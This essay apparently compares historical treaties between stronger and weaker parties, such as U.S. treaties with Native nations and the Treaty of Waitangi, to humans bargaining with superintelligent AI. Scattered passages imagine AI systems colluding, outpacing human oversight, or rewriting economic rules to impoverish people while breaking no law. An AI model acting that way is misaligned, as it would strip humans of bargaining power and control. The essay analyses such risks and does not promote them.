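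Rivalry among foreign powers gave Japan a choice of teachers and suppliers, and made each power wary of letting another take over. Japan gained less from this than it might have, because the treaties generally entitled each power to any privilege Japan granted another. Bengal lost the advantage of foreign rivalry when Clive took Chandernagore from the French. Competition among AI developers or systems might help humans as it helped Japan, unless they worked together as the four navies did against Choshu. Rivalry also helps the weaker side only while it has something to offer.

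Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. Japan had 41 years between Perry's arrival and the treaty with Britain. Western technology kept improving, but Japan could learn existing methods faster than Westerners invented new ones.

Whether and when a follower catches up depends on the relative speeds. Suppose a follower is 40 years behind at the leader's original pace, and by copying it covers three years of progress every calendar year. If the leader keeps its original pace, the gap shrinks by two years annually and closes after 40 ÷ (3 − 1) = 20 years. If the leader speeds up to 2.5 years of progress per year, closing the gap takes 40 ÷ (3 − 2.5) = 80 years, and if it speeds up to 3 or more, the gap never closes.

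AI that helps design better AI could improve too fast for humans to keep up, even if they learned from it as fast as they could. People still build AI systems and could agree to build them more slowly, whereas the Japanese government had no control over how fast British shipyards worked. Slowing down would give humans more time to prepare, but it wouldn't enable them to match AI the way Japanese students could match their teachers.

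## United States treaties with Native nations

The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*, and treaties were its main way of acquiring their land. During those ninety years, the country went from fearing its Native neighbours to being able to defeat any of them. So many of the treaties survive that researchers can measure how their terms changed as the country grew stronger, which nobody can do for Tlaxcala or Vilcabamba.

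The terms of the treaties became harsher from the 1820s, well before the United States had a large army. American courts enforced some of the treaty promises in the twentieth century, but by then Native nations had lost nearly all their land.

### Why the early republic bought land

In September 1783 George Washington advised Congress to buy Native land instead of driving people off it. He wrote that the country could gain only land from a war, and that buying the land would cost less. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, made much the same argument in 1790.

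The new United States government had good reasons to avoid a war with Native nations. It had little money and, according to the historian Robert Wooster, fewer than 4,000 soldiers in 1794. Britain still held Canada, Spain held Florida and the land west of the Mississippi, and either might have backed a Native enemy. In 1763 the nations of the Great Lakes had captured most of the British forts in their region and killed or captured about 2,000 colonists. Northern nations defeated American expeditions in 1790 and 1791, before General Anthony Wayne beat them at Fallen Timbers, in present-day Ohio, in 1794. The government also hoped to raise money by selling western land to settlers, who would pay less for a farm in a war zone.

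In 1790, Congress made the federal government the only lawful buyer of Native land, as the British king had done for the Crown in 1763. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that this rule kept prices down because Americans couldn't bid against one another. In the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, France sold the United States little more than this kind of exclusive right to negotiate with the nations who lived there, and the government still had to buy the land from them.

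Kades uses a simple game to show why a Native nation that was sure to lose a war could still be paid for its land. A peaceful transfer is worth 10 units to the two sides together, and each side can stand firm or compromise. Each pair of numbers gives the American payoff first and the Native payoff second.

| | Native nation stands firm | Native nation compromises |
|---|---|---|
| United States stands firm | War: 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
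| United States compromises | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and a Native nation are dividing 10 units, and that a war would destroy 8 of them, leaving 2 for the United States and none for the Native nation. Both sides then do better with any peaceful division that gives the United States between 3 and 9 units. American negotiators used bluffs, bribes and threats to get closer to 9. The example illustrates how the weaker side's share came from the losses the stronger side would have suffered in beating it.

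The legal scholar Felix Cohen pointed out that by the end of the eighteenth century Americans outnumbered Native people east of the Mississippi by at least twenty to one, yet the government kept paying for land. He took this as a sign of respect for Native property. Kades replies that driving people out would still have been very expensive. Some officials probably did believe in fair dealing, but the terms for Native nations got worse as the cost of fighting fell, which is easier to explain if cost was the main restraint.

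Under this land-seeking rule, Americans gained little from the people who lived on the land they wanted. French fur traders had needed Native trappers, and Kades suggests this may be why the French had more peaceful relations with Native people than British farmers did.

### Three studies of how the bargains changed

The political scientist Arthur Spirling collected nearly 600 documents from 1784 to 1911 for *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). They include ratified treaties, treaties that the Senate rejected, and the statutes and presidential orders that later replaced treaties. Spirling used software to measure how similar the texts were, and found that they varied mainly along a single scale, from mild agreements to harsh ones that took a great deal of land and other resources.

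Spirling reports in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* that the crucial change came in the 1820s, when an increasingly powerful United States began to drive harder bargains. There is little sign of a change in 1871, when the president lost the power to make treaties with Native nations and the House of Representatives gained a say in land agreements.

A scale based on wording can't show whether anyone kept the promises. In the treaty that led to the removal of the Cherokees, for example, the United States promised them $5 million and a delegate in the House of Representatives, terms that look generous on paper.

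In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) ask when Americans bought Native land and when they fought for it. They assume that the price of land depends on what each side expects to happen in a war. As in Fearon's model, growing American strength should then have lowered the price without necessarily leading to more fighting.

They explain the fighting partly by who paid for it. Early settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had a reason to negotiate. A standing army moved the cost to taxpayers. It also created professional soldiers whose "personal welfare increases with warfare", as quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

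Anderson and McChesney tested this by counting treaties and battles in each decade. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties in the next thirty years. After the army grew during the Civil War, battles became much more common and treaties stopped. *Raid or Trade?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830.

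Force could shape a treaty even in a decade with few battles, so counting treaties as trade is misleading when one side signs under threat. Kades calls the choice between raiding and trading a false one, because American negotiators mixed payments with fraud and intimidation. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis that Anderson supervised, Wood (1992) also concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for land.

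In the third study, the economists Ann Carlos, Donna Feir and Angela Redish (2022) looked at where land changed hands as well as when. For each present-day county, they recorded the first year between 1790 and 1871 in which a Native nation ceded any land there. They estimated how the number of settlers nearby affected the chance of a cession in each decade. They found that even a thinly settled neighbouring county made a cession more likely, after allowing for how many settlers already lived in the county itself.

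They also mapped how often the government returned to take more land. Some counties went through five land transfers, by treaty, statute or presidential order. Spirling's results suggest that Native nations got worse terms as the number of settlers grew. If their property rights had been secure, the growing demand for land would have brought them a better price.

| Study | Evidence | Main finding | Explanation |
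|---|---|---|---|
| Spirling | Wording of nearly 600 documents | Terms turned harsher in the 1820s | Growing American economic and military power |
| Anderson and McChesney | Treaties and battles in each decade | Battles outnumbered treaties from the 1840s | A standing army made force cheaper for settlers |
| Carlos, Feir and Redish | Land cessions by county | Cessions followed nearby settlement | Settlers, courts, railways and violence weakened Native bargaining power |

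All three studies attribute the worsening deals to Native nations' loss of bargaining power. Together they also suggest that treaties became harsher about twenty years before battles began to outnumber treaties. Anyone judging the relationship by the amount of fighting would have noticed the change late. Humans could also be late to notice such a change with AI if they kept reaching peaceful agreements with it and each agreement left them with less.

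The standing army explains the later violence better than it explains the earlier harshness of treaty terms. Wooster gives just over 7,000 soldiers for 1834 and about 28,000 for 1874, so the army was still small when the terms worsened. It is also uncertain when the standing army began. Reason's summary dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute article dates it to the end of the Civil War in 1865.

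The studies also disagree about how much institutions matter. Spirling concludes that they make little difference when one side is overwhelmingly powerful. Anderson and McChesney blame an institution, the army, for much of the violence, and Carlos, Feir and Redish think courts and land laws helped to shift the balance of power in the first place. Spirling tested only the replacement of one set of American negotiators with another, which is quite a narrow institutional change, so the studies disagree less than they first appear to.

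### Courts and the removal of the Cherokees

The Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Marshall redefined Native land rights in three cases. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), two parties claimed the same land in Illinois, one through private purchases from Native nations in the 1770s and the other through a federal sale in 1818. The Court upheld the federal sale. Marshall wrote that Native nations had a right to occupy their land, but that European "discovery" had limited their sovereignty and their power to sell the land to whomever they liked.

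The next two cases arose because Georgia wanted the Cherokees' farmland, where prospectors had found gold. The Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop the state from taking over their territory. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall wrote that the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state, so the Court couldn't hear their case. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

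That ruling did not save the Cherokees. President Andrew Jackson supported removal, and Congress had already passed a law in 1830 to exchange Native land in the east for land beyond the Mississippi and pay for the moves. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota without their government's authority, and the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma. Perhaps 4,000 of them died in camps or on the journey, now known as the Trail of Tears.

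*Worcester* shows that a legal victory achieves little when nobody powerful wants to enforce it. The Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and a favourable Supreme Court judgment, but these did not put enough pressure on the president or Georgia to make them give up removal.

### Settlers the government couldn't control

Federal officials often tried to keep settlers off Native land. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to remove squatters, who settled on land they didn't own, but the army rarely did so. Buying land legally was expensive. In 1820 the smallest plot the government sold was 80 acres at $1.25 an acre, or $100 in cash, when a farm labourer in Massachusetts earned about a dollar a day.

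The settler population also grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and squatters became a large group of voters. From 1830 Congress passed temporary laws giving squatters the first right to buy the land they had occupied, and it made that right permanent in 1841. People who expected Congress to legalise their claims had more reason to occupy land early.

In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties with the United States, agreeing to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations also lost the land they had meant to keep. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that once miners wanted it, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

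This was partly an excuse, since Weller represented those miners, but he was also describing a real weakness in any promise from a divided power. The United States sometimes meant to keep its promises but couldn't make its own citizens respect them, a difficulty that the commitment problem doesn't cover. An AI system that negotiated honestly with humans might likewise be unable to make other AI systems, or later versions of itself, respect the agreement.

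The railways brought settlers even faster. In 1862 Congress promised land to the builders of the first transcontinental line along its route, which crossed Native territory. The same law committed the government to ending Native title there "as rapidly as may be". When the builders finished in 1869, part of the line in Nevada still crossed land that no nation had ceded.

Native people fared better where fewer settlers wanted their land. In the late 1830s, officials pressed Michigan's Native population of about 8,000 to move west, but only 651 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living in Michigan on reservations or on land they had bought with their treaty payments. Their legal position was no stronger than that of the Cherokees, but Michigan's soil and climate were less attractive to settlers than Georgia's.

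### What the trends can't show

Over the same few decades, settlers multiplied, the army grew, the courts narrowed Native rights, and European powers stopped being useful allies. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains dates the shift in population balance to the years after 1812. Any of these trends could have weakened Native nations and led to harsher treaties, so the correlation alone can't show which mattered most.

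Railways and a large army came too late to explain why treaty terms worsened in the 1820s. The growing number of settlers, Native nations' loss of European allies and the *Johnson* ruling of 1823 all fit the timing.

Disease also weakened Native nations' bargaining position, and Kades thinks it mattered far more than fighting. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed large parts of many nations before they began negotiating. Settlers' farms and livestock then drove away the game that people hunted, so land near a settlement was worth less to its owners, who would accept less for it. Both changes left a nation worse off if negotiations failed, without anyone having to threaten it. AI could similarly weaken people's bargaining position by reducing the value of their jobs or skills, even if no AI had tried to harm them.

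The county evidence is stronger than a national trend because it compares different places. But causation may run both ways, since settlers may have moved to areas where they expected the government to get the land soon. Good soil would also have attracted both settlers and treaty commissioners. Nobody has found a comparison for the American treaties as clean as Dell's in Peru, so the treaties are much better evidence that terms followed power than of how much each source of power contributed.

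### The end of treaty-making in 1871

Under the Constitution, the president makes treaties and the Senate approves them. The House therefore had to fund treaties with Native nations but had no say in their terms. It wanted more control, and in 1871 Congress added a sentence to a spending bill saying that the United States would make no more treaties with Native nations. Congress consulted no Native leaders, but it agreed to honour the treaties already in force.

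Ely Parker, a Seneca who ran the government's Indian office, made some of the strongest criticisms of treaty-making. He argued that a treaty needs two sovereign powers, each with enough "authority and force to compel a compliance", and that Native nations no longer had enough. He called further treaties a "cruel farce". His argument resembles the commitment problem, though he used it to defend giving the weaker side less.

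Historians disagree about how much the 1871 ban on new treaties mattered. Congress went on approving agreements with Native nations that looked much like treaties, and Bunk's *Ely Parker's Ambivalent Legacy* questions the usual assumption that 1871 was a sharp break. American Indian magazine places the ban within a wider attack on tribal government. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break existing treaties. Under a policy of dividing reservations into private plots, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

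Spirling's finding that the end of treaty-making in 1871 made little difference to the terms is convincing, but it's weak support for a general lesson about institutions. *Reservations and Federal Power* explains that the House could end treaty-making because the federal government had become so much stronger. By then the terms had been getting worse for fifty years. Giving the House a say alongside the president and the Senate was never likely to help Native nations, because House voters wanted their land. A fairer test would examine institutions that could make the United States keep its promises, mainly its own courts.

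### Promises that courts later enforced

In treaties of 1854 and 1855, nations in what is now the state of Washington gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places. The Supreme Court upheld one such right in 1905, during the period Spirling studied, but the state kept arresting Native fishermen for decades. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable fish, and the Supreme Court largely agreed in 1979.

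California's nations had no ratified treaties to take to court, although Congress later let them claim some money. The two regions differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that ratification, which made little practical difference in the 1850s, greatly helped the signers' descendants.

The most far-reaching recent case concerned the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, which the United States had also forced to move to present-day Oklahoma. Treaties promised the Nation a permanent home there. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Congress had never ended the Muscogee reservation. Oklahoma therefore had no power to try Native people for serious crimes on about three million acres, including most of Tulsa. Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations.

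Carlos, Feir and Redish distinguish between owning land and having sovereignty over it, which means being able to make and enforce laws there. Through *McGirt*, the Muscogee Nation regained some sovereignty over its reservation, but private owners, including homeowners in Tulsa, kept their property.

That sovereignty has had practical effects. KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) illustrates how much tribal courts' work has grown. Tribes are also suing to stop Oklahoma from requiring their citizens to buy state licences to hunt and fish on reservation land. Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says* reports that a judge found their claims plausible enough to proceed.

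Other rulings have gone against Native nations. In 2022, after one justice in the *McGirt* majority died, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that states can also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. In October 2026, a federal court ruled two to one against the Pawnee Nation in a dispute over environmental authority on tribal land in Oklahoma (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). Two further cases could settle whether the Osage reservation still exists and whether the Muscogee Nation has authority over citizens of other tribes. An appeals court was due to hear both on 17 November 2026 (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

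Spirling's lesson therefore holds up well for the nineteenth century but less well for the period since. Treaties did little to stop the United States from taking land while its citizens were eager to have it. The surviving texts became useful once the country was secure and could keep some of the old promises while giving up relatively little. Courts were less generous when keeping a promise meant giving up more. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Lakota and other Sioux nations because the government had taken the Black Hills in 1877 in breach of a treaty. It did not return the land, and the Sioux have refused the money.

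Native nations also had help that humans might not have with a superintelligent AI. American judges shared a legal tradition with the officials who signed the treaties, and the government usually obeyed court rulings. From 1924 all Native people born in the United States were citizens, and they could look for allies among other voters. A written agreement between humans and AI might become valuable as the treaties did if powerful AI systems had something like a court and cared about keeping old promises. Humans would also have to survive as organised communities long enough to make a claim. The Muscogee Nation waited more than a century for the ruling in *McGirt*, and Congress could still end its reservation by passing a law that clearly says so.

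## New Zealand and Australia: one empire, with and without a treaty

Britain founded its first Australian colony in 1788 without a treaty, and never bought the land from the people who lived there. In 1840 it signed a treaty with the Māori of New Zealand, and it soon accepted that they owned the whole country and began buying it. For about a century the two policies had similar results. The legal historian Stuart Banner (2000), in *Conquest by Contract*, reports that Māori land fell from over 60 million acres in 1800 to 7 million in 1911, and that Māori ended up nearly as poor as Aboriginal Australians. The treaty became far more useful to Māori after 1975.

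### Māori strength before 1840

About 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand in 1840. Māori had traded flax, timber, pork and potatoes with visiting ships for decades, often for guns. Tribes that got muskets early attacked tribes that had none, and these wars may have killed 20,000 people. The survivors were well armed, and a European could live among them only if a chief allowed it.

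Early settlers therefore bought their land. According to Banner, a buyer approached the chiefs, who consulted everyone with a claim and then shared out the payment. In 1839 speculators rushed in, expecting British rule to raise land prices. The New Zealand Company claimed about 20 million acres for goods worth £45,000, and two men from Sydney claimed the entire South Island. Most of the sellers had no authority to sell. A government commission later examined claims to 9.3 million acres and found that buyers had validly obtained only 468,000.

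Massey University Press' *Extract from Becoming Aotearoa* describes how Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an economist and ex-convict, persuaded investors and some politicians that Britain's future and their own prosperity lay in colonising New Zealand. The British government sent a naval officer, William Hobson, to obtain a treaty, partly to control Wakefield's settlers.

### The Treaty of Waitangi in two languages

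Hobson and the first group of chiefs signed the treaty at Waitangi on 6 February 1840. The missionary Henry Williams had translated the English draft into Māori. According to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024), more than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text and about 40 signed the English one.

| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chiefs give the Queen sovereignty | Chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, or governance |
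| 2 | Māori keep possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, and the Crown alone may buy land | Chiefs keep *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority, over lands, villages and treasured things, and the Crown may buy land |
| 3 | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

A chief who read the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he would keep governing his own people. NZHistory, a government website, suggests that what people said at the signings may have mattered more than either text, but the speeches gave much the same impression. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* explains that the speeches stressed the benefits and a personal bond with Queen Victoria, and gave little hint of the restrictions to come. Te Papa, the national museum, records that the missionary William Colenso feared at the time that Māori did not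 understand what they were signing.

### How Māori lost most of their land

The treaty made the Crown the only legal buyer of Māori land, which kept prices low, as the same rule had in the United States. By 1844 the colonial government had paid slightly more than £4,000 for land and sold land for over £40,000. Between 1846 and 1853 it bought 32.6 million acres, nearly half the country, for less than a halfpenny an acre on average.

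In the Hawke's Bay district, the government paid a little over sixpence an acre for land before 1862. After it allowed competition in 1865, private buyers paid an average of 13½ shillings, about 27 times as much. Better land and a growing settler population probably explain some of the increase, but a single buyer had little reason to offer a fair price. In 1844, Governor Robert FitzRoy had let settlers buy directly from Māori. The British government recalled him, and a new law made private purchases a crime.

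Māori could still fight, and a northern war in 1845–46 ended without a clear winner. In 1858 several North Island tribes chose a king, and his supporters tried to stop land sales. Fighting broke out in Taranaki in 1860 over a disputed purchase, and in 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato region, where the king had his main support. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches beat back about 1,700 British troops, killing or wounding more than 100. But Māori fighters had to go home to grow food, while Britain could send more than 10,000 professional soldiers. Some tribes also fought for the Crown. The wars ended in 1872.

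The government confiscated a few million acres during these wars, some of it from people who had never fought. It did more lasting harm through the Native Land Court, which it set up in 1865 to turn communal ownership into individual titles that settlers could easily buy. Lorincz (2008), in a review of Banner's later book, *Possessing the Pacific*, calls this "conquest through laws" and explains that any one person could bring a tribe's land before the court, and that owners who stayed away risked losing everything. Fees for surveyors, lawyers and the court could exceed the value of the land.

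| Date | Māori | Other residents | Māori land in acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | about 80,000 | 2,000 | nearly all of 66 million |
| 1858–1860 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 21 million |
| 1891–1896 | 42,000 | 700,000 | 11 million |
| 1911 | about 50,000 | 1 million | 7 million |
| 2023 | 890,000 | 4.1 million | about 3.5 million |

Introduced diseases caused most of the population decline. Settlers outnumbered Māori within twenty years of the treaty, and the main wars began soon afterwards.

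Banner argues that Māori would have ended the century much poorer even if every buyer had been honest and every seller well informed, because settlers wrote the rules of the market. A superintelligent AI that could rewrite the rules of an economy might likewise impoverish people without breaking any law or contract.

### Four seats in parliament

In 1867 the New Zealand parliament created four seats for Māori voters. Men normally needed property of their own to vote, and most Māori land belonged to whole communities. The new law gave the vote to all Māori men over 21, twelve years before other men could vote without owning property.

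Māori had four seats in parliament and settlers had 72. If seats had been allocated by population, Māori would have had about 15. They also had no veto, whereas Lebanese Christians and Turkish Cypriots got more seats than their numbers justified. Parliament kept the number of Māori seats at four until the 1990s. The seats gave Māori a permanent voice in parliament, but four members could not stop the land laws.

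### Australia and Batman's agreement

In 1768 the British government told James Cook to claim land in the Pacific only "with the consent of the natives" or if he found it uninhabited. Cook claimed Australia's east coast in 1770 without consent. The fleet that founded Sydney in 1788 brought about a thousand people, including armed marines, so unlike traders in New Zealand, the settlers didn't depend on local goodwill. The colony treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to nobody.

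Several hundred thousand people lived there. The archaeologists White and Mulvaney estimate 750,000, according to Mabo Native Title, an online history of Aboriginal land rights. The true number is unknowable, partly because epidemics probably killed many people before any settler could count them.

In 1835 a settler named John Batman did try to make a treaty. He persuaded Aboriginal elders near present-day Melbourne to put their marks on agreements for 600,000 acres, in return for blankets, axes, flour and a yearly payment. Knapman, a historian, cites a newspaper report that the payments would cost £200 a year and argues that this was not a trifling sum. That is about a twelfth of a penny per acre a year, so within seven years Batman would have paid more per acre than the New Zealand government did in the late 1840s. But the elders may not have thought they were selling the land.

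Governor Richard Bourke's *Proclamation* called the area "vacant Lands of the Crown" and Batman's treaty a pretence. According to eMelbourne's *Batman's Treaties*, officials voided the agreements because only the Crown could buy Aboriginal land, which let them avoid deciding whether the elders had a right to sell it. Five years later the Crown claimed the same exclusive right in New Zealand, where it bought the land, though cheaply. In Australia it kept granting land to settlers without paying the inhabitants.

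### The near-destruction of Aboriginal Tasmanians

Aboriginal Tasmanians, or palawa, lost almost all their land and most of their people within thirty years of the first official British settlement in 1803. This account relies mainly on Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (2024). Settlers took the coasts first, then the inland grasslands, which the palawa had kept open by controlled burning and which were ideal for sheep. The palawa fought back, at first mainly against kangaroo hunters and their dogs. By the late 1820s they were raiding huts for flour.

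Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to sweep the settled districts, and they caught almost nobody. George Augustus Robinson, who ran a mission station, then persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal people to surrender, and the government exiled them to Flinders Island. Between 1832 and 1841, 161 people died there and only seven babies lived to their first birthday.

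Estimates of the original population range from 800 to 20,000. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart work backwards from records of at least 311 people alive in January 1831. They estimate what share of the original population could have survived disease, falling birth rates, violence and the loss of food.

| Assumption about crusted scabies, 1816–1826 | Share still alive | Implied original population |
|---|---|---|
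| No effect | 8.08% | 3,848 |
| 2.5% of people infected | 4.58% | 6,789 |
| 5% of people infected | 3.08% | 10,093 |

If the records missed a sixth of the survivors, the highest estimate rises to 12,106. A small change in the assumed surviving share greatly changes the answer. The first row also subtracts 27.2 percentage points for lung disease, although infertility had already cut the modelled population to 70% of its original size. Subtracting 27.2% of the remaining people instead would leave 16% alive and imply an original population of about 1,900. Two researchers counted known bands in the 1970s and later and got about 3,000 to 5,000 people, so a few thousand seems the safest estimate.

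Byard and Maxwell-Stewart favour a higher figure for the original population. They estimate about 800 violent deaths and note that weapons usually cause only about a quarter of the deaths in a war. If the original population was 3,848, violence would account for more than half of the deaths they attribute to conflict and lost resources. This comparison is weak evidence for a larger population, because killings by small armed parties may not follow the same pattern as other wars.

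A historian quoted on So That We Remember estimates that about 600 Aboriginal people died violently in eastern Tasmania between 1824 and 1831, along with 219 colonists. Judged by the ratio of deaths, this was the most evenly matched frontier war in Australia. But only the colonists could replace their losses with new arrivals. Some palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) women survived with sealers on islands off the coast, and many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from them.

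### Why Britain recognised ownership in only one place

Banner's *Possessing the Pacific* (2007) compares land policy in eight regions, including Fiji, Hawaii and California. A Publishers Weekly review lists his main explanations for the differences as the speed of settlement, the political organisation of the native people and, above all, farming. The British associated owning land with cultivating it. Cook's party admired the neat Māori gardens and reed fences, but saw Aboriginal people hunting and gathering and assumed they did not own the land.

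Banner also stresses whether settlers or the government arrived first. Individual settlers in New Zealand were too weak to take land, so they bought it, and by 1840 they wanted the government to recognise Māori ownership because their own titles depended on it. Australian settlers had received their land from the Crown, so recognising Aboriginal ownership would have threatened their titles. Once settlers had invested in either system, it was hard to change. According to Quadrant's *Why New Zealand Has a Treaty and Australia Doesn't*, Banner asks what might have happened if small groups of traders, missionaries and sealers had slowly settled Australia instead. Sealers reached Tasmania only about six years before the government did.

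Several explanations fit the contrast between the two colonies.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Officials admired Māori crops and dismissed Aboriginal land use | Colonists on Vancouver Island also bought land from people who lived mainly by fishing |
| Military strength | Māori could have wiped out the early settlements | Aboriginal Tasmanians also fought hard but got no treaty |
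| Political organisation | Māori chiefs could negotiate for whole communities | Māori had no central government in 1840 |
| Timing | Traders and speculators reached New Zealand long before British rule | Officials refused to recognise Batman's purchase in 1835 |
| Humanitarian opinion | Campaigners against slavery had influence in London in the 1830s | The same government continued to give away Aboriginal land |

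Lorincz suspects that military strength mattered more than Banner admits. Banner suggests that the British might have recognised Aboriginal property if they had understood Aboriginal life better. Lorincz replies that American settlers in California had centuries of colonial experience and still refused to buy land. In Oregon, where settlements were small and Native nations fought back, Congress paid for new treaties after the Senate had rejected the first ones, but it never did so for California.

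The historian Bain Attwood attributes the difference mainly to timing. In 1788 no foreign power was giving Aboriginal people guns in return for land and alliances, so Britain did not need a treaty with them. By 1840 Britons had bought land from Māori, and Britain had at times acknowledged Māori sovereignty. In *Protection vs Native Title*, Ford praises Attwood's research but thinks he wrongly dismisses officials who took Māori rights seriously. In 1830, for example, the government lawyer James Stephen called Māori "the owners and sovereigns of the soil".

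The two colonies differed in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Māori military strength seems to best explain why the first settlers in New Zealand bought land. Timing explains why Hobson then had to deal with so many existing land claims, and the fact that Māori farmed gave officials a respectable reason to treat them as owners. Humanitarian opinion, strengthened by the disaster in Tasmania, probably influenced the wording of the treaty. Arthur came to think that failing to make a treaty in Tasmania at the start had been a fatal error. But concern in London rarely stopped settlers who wanted land.

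AI may resemble the early New Zealand traders in one respect. People already own nearly everything it would need at first, so an AI that bought property under human law would have a reason to uphold that law. The settlers had a similar interest in Māori ownership, but they still changed the rules about who could buy, who could sell and who paid the fees.

### The Waitangi Tribunal and the Mabo judgment

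In 1877 a New Zealand judge called the treaty "a simple nullity", and for a century Māori could rarely use it in court. Their numbers had begun to recover by 1900, and after the Second World War many moved to the cities, where protest movements grew. In 1975, as Māori marched the length of the North Island against further land loss, parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty. At first the tribunal could consider only new breaches, but from 1985 it could consider any since 1840.

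The law also requires the tribunal to "decide issues raised by the differences" between the two texts, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*. In 2014 the tribunal found that Māori did not cede sovereignty in the treaty, as Morrison and Huygens note. The Crown still governs, however, and the courts accept its right to do so.

Most of the tribunal's findings are only recommendations, but they have helped tribes negotiate settlements. Waikato-Tainui, whose land the Crown confiscated in the 1860s, settled in 1995 for an apology, land and money worth NZ$170 million. Settlements return only a small fraction of what the tribes lost, and since 1993 the tribunal has generally been unable to recommend returning privately owned land.

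Australia had no treaty for a court to interpret. In 1992, in *Mabo v. Queensland*, the High Court ruled that the Meriam people still had rights to their land on the Murray Islands, which Queensland had annexed in 1879. The judges rejected *terra nullius* and held that the common law could recognise native title. The Meriam had an unusually strong case because their gardens had known boundaries and few outsiders had wanted their islands.

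Native title generally survives only where governments haven't granted the land to somebody else and the claimants have kept up their traditional connection to it. In 2002 the High Court rejected a claim by the Yorta Yorta people of south-eastern Australia because colonisation had interrupted their traditional laws and customs. The people who lost most to colonisation may therefore find it hardest to prove a claim.

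Even a successful claim may bring limited benefits. Quillette (2025) describes a settlement in which the Noongar people of Western Australia gave up native title over 200,000 square kilometres in return for money and land. Most of the land they received was vacant Crown land, not city property, and the settlement did not deal with sovereignty.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In New Zealand, a party in the governing coalition introduced a bill to redefine the principles of the treaty. Tens of thousands of people marched against it, and parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025. The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (2026) profiles Tania Waikato, a lawyer who campaigned against the government's treaty policies and won a seat for the Greens in November 2026.

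Election-night results put Te Pāti Māori, a Māori rights party, ahead in five of the seven Māori seats (Rātana, 2026, *Te Pāti Māori holds five seats despite turmoil, as Greens surge*). Preliminary results also gave the new parliament 36 members of Māori descent, or about 27%. That is more than the Māori share of the population, but these members belong to parties on both sides and don't vote as a bloc. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) profiles the newcomers.

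The governing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). That was one short of a majority, so the prime minister needed support from the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power (Reuters, 2026, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*). In *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*, Tahana (2026) calls relations between the Crown and Māori the worst in generations and thinks they could get worse. A simple majority in parliament could abolish the Māori seats or the tribunal.

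In 2023, about 60% of Australian voters rejected a proposal to give Indigenous people an advisory body in the constitution. The state of Victoria signed the country's first formal treaty with Aboriginal people in November 2025, and the state opposition promised to repeal it.

### What made redress possible

Māori and the Meriam could make claims because they had survived as communities that remembered what they had lost. So few Aboriginal people survived in Tasmania that native title has achieved very little there. Aboriginal Tasmanians recovered their first substantial sites, 12 in all, through a 1995 state law.

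The claimants also needed courts or tribunals that could rule against the government and expect it to obey. The *Mabo* judgment shows that claimants didn't strictly need a treaty. But the Treaty of Waitangi gave Māori a basis for much broader claims, including ones about language, fisheries and political authority. Ford thinks the treaty's words outlasted the complicated politics that produced them, and treaty rights in the United States have a similar history.

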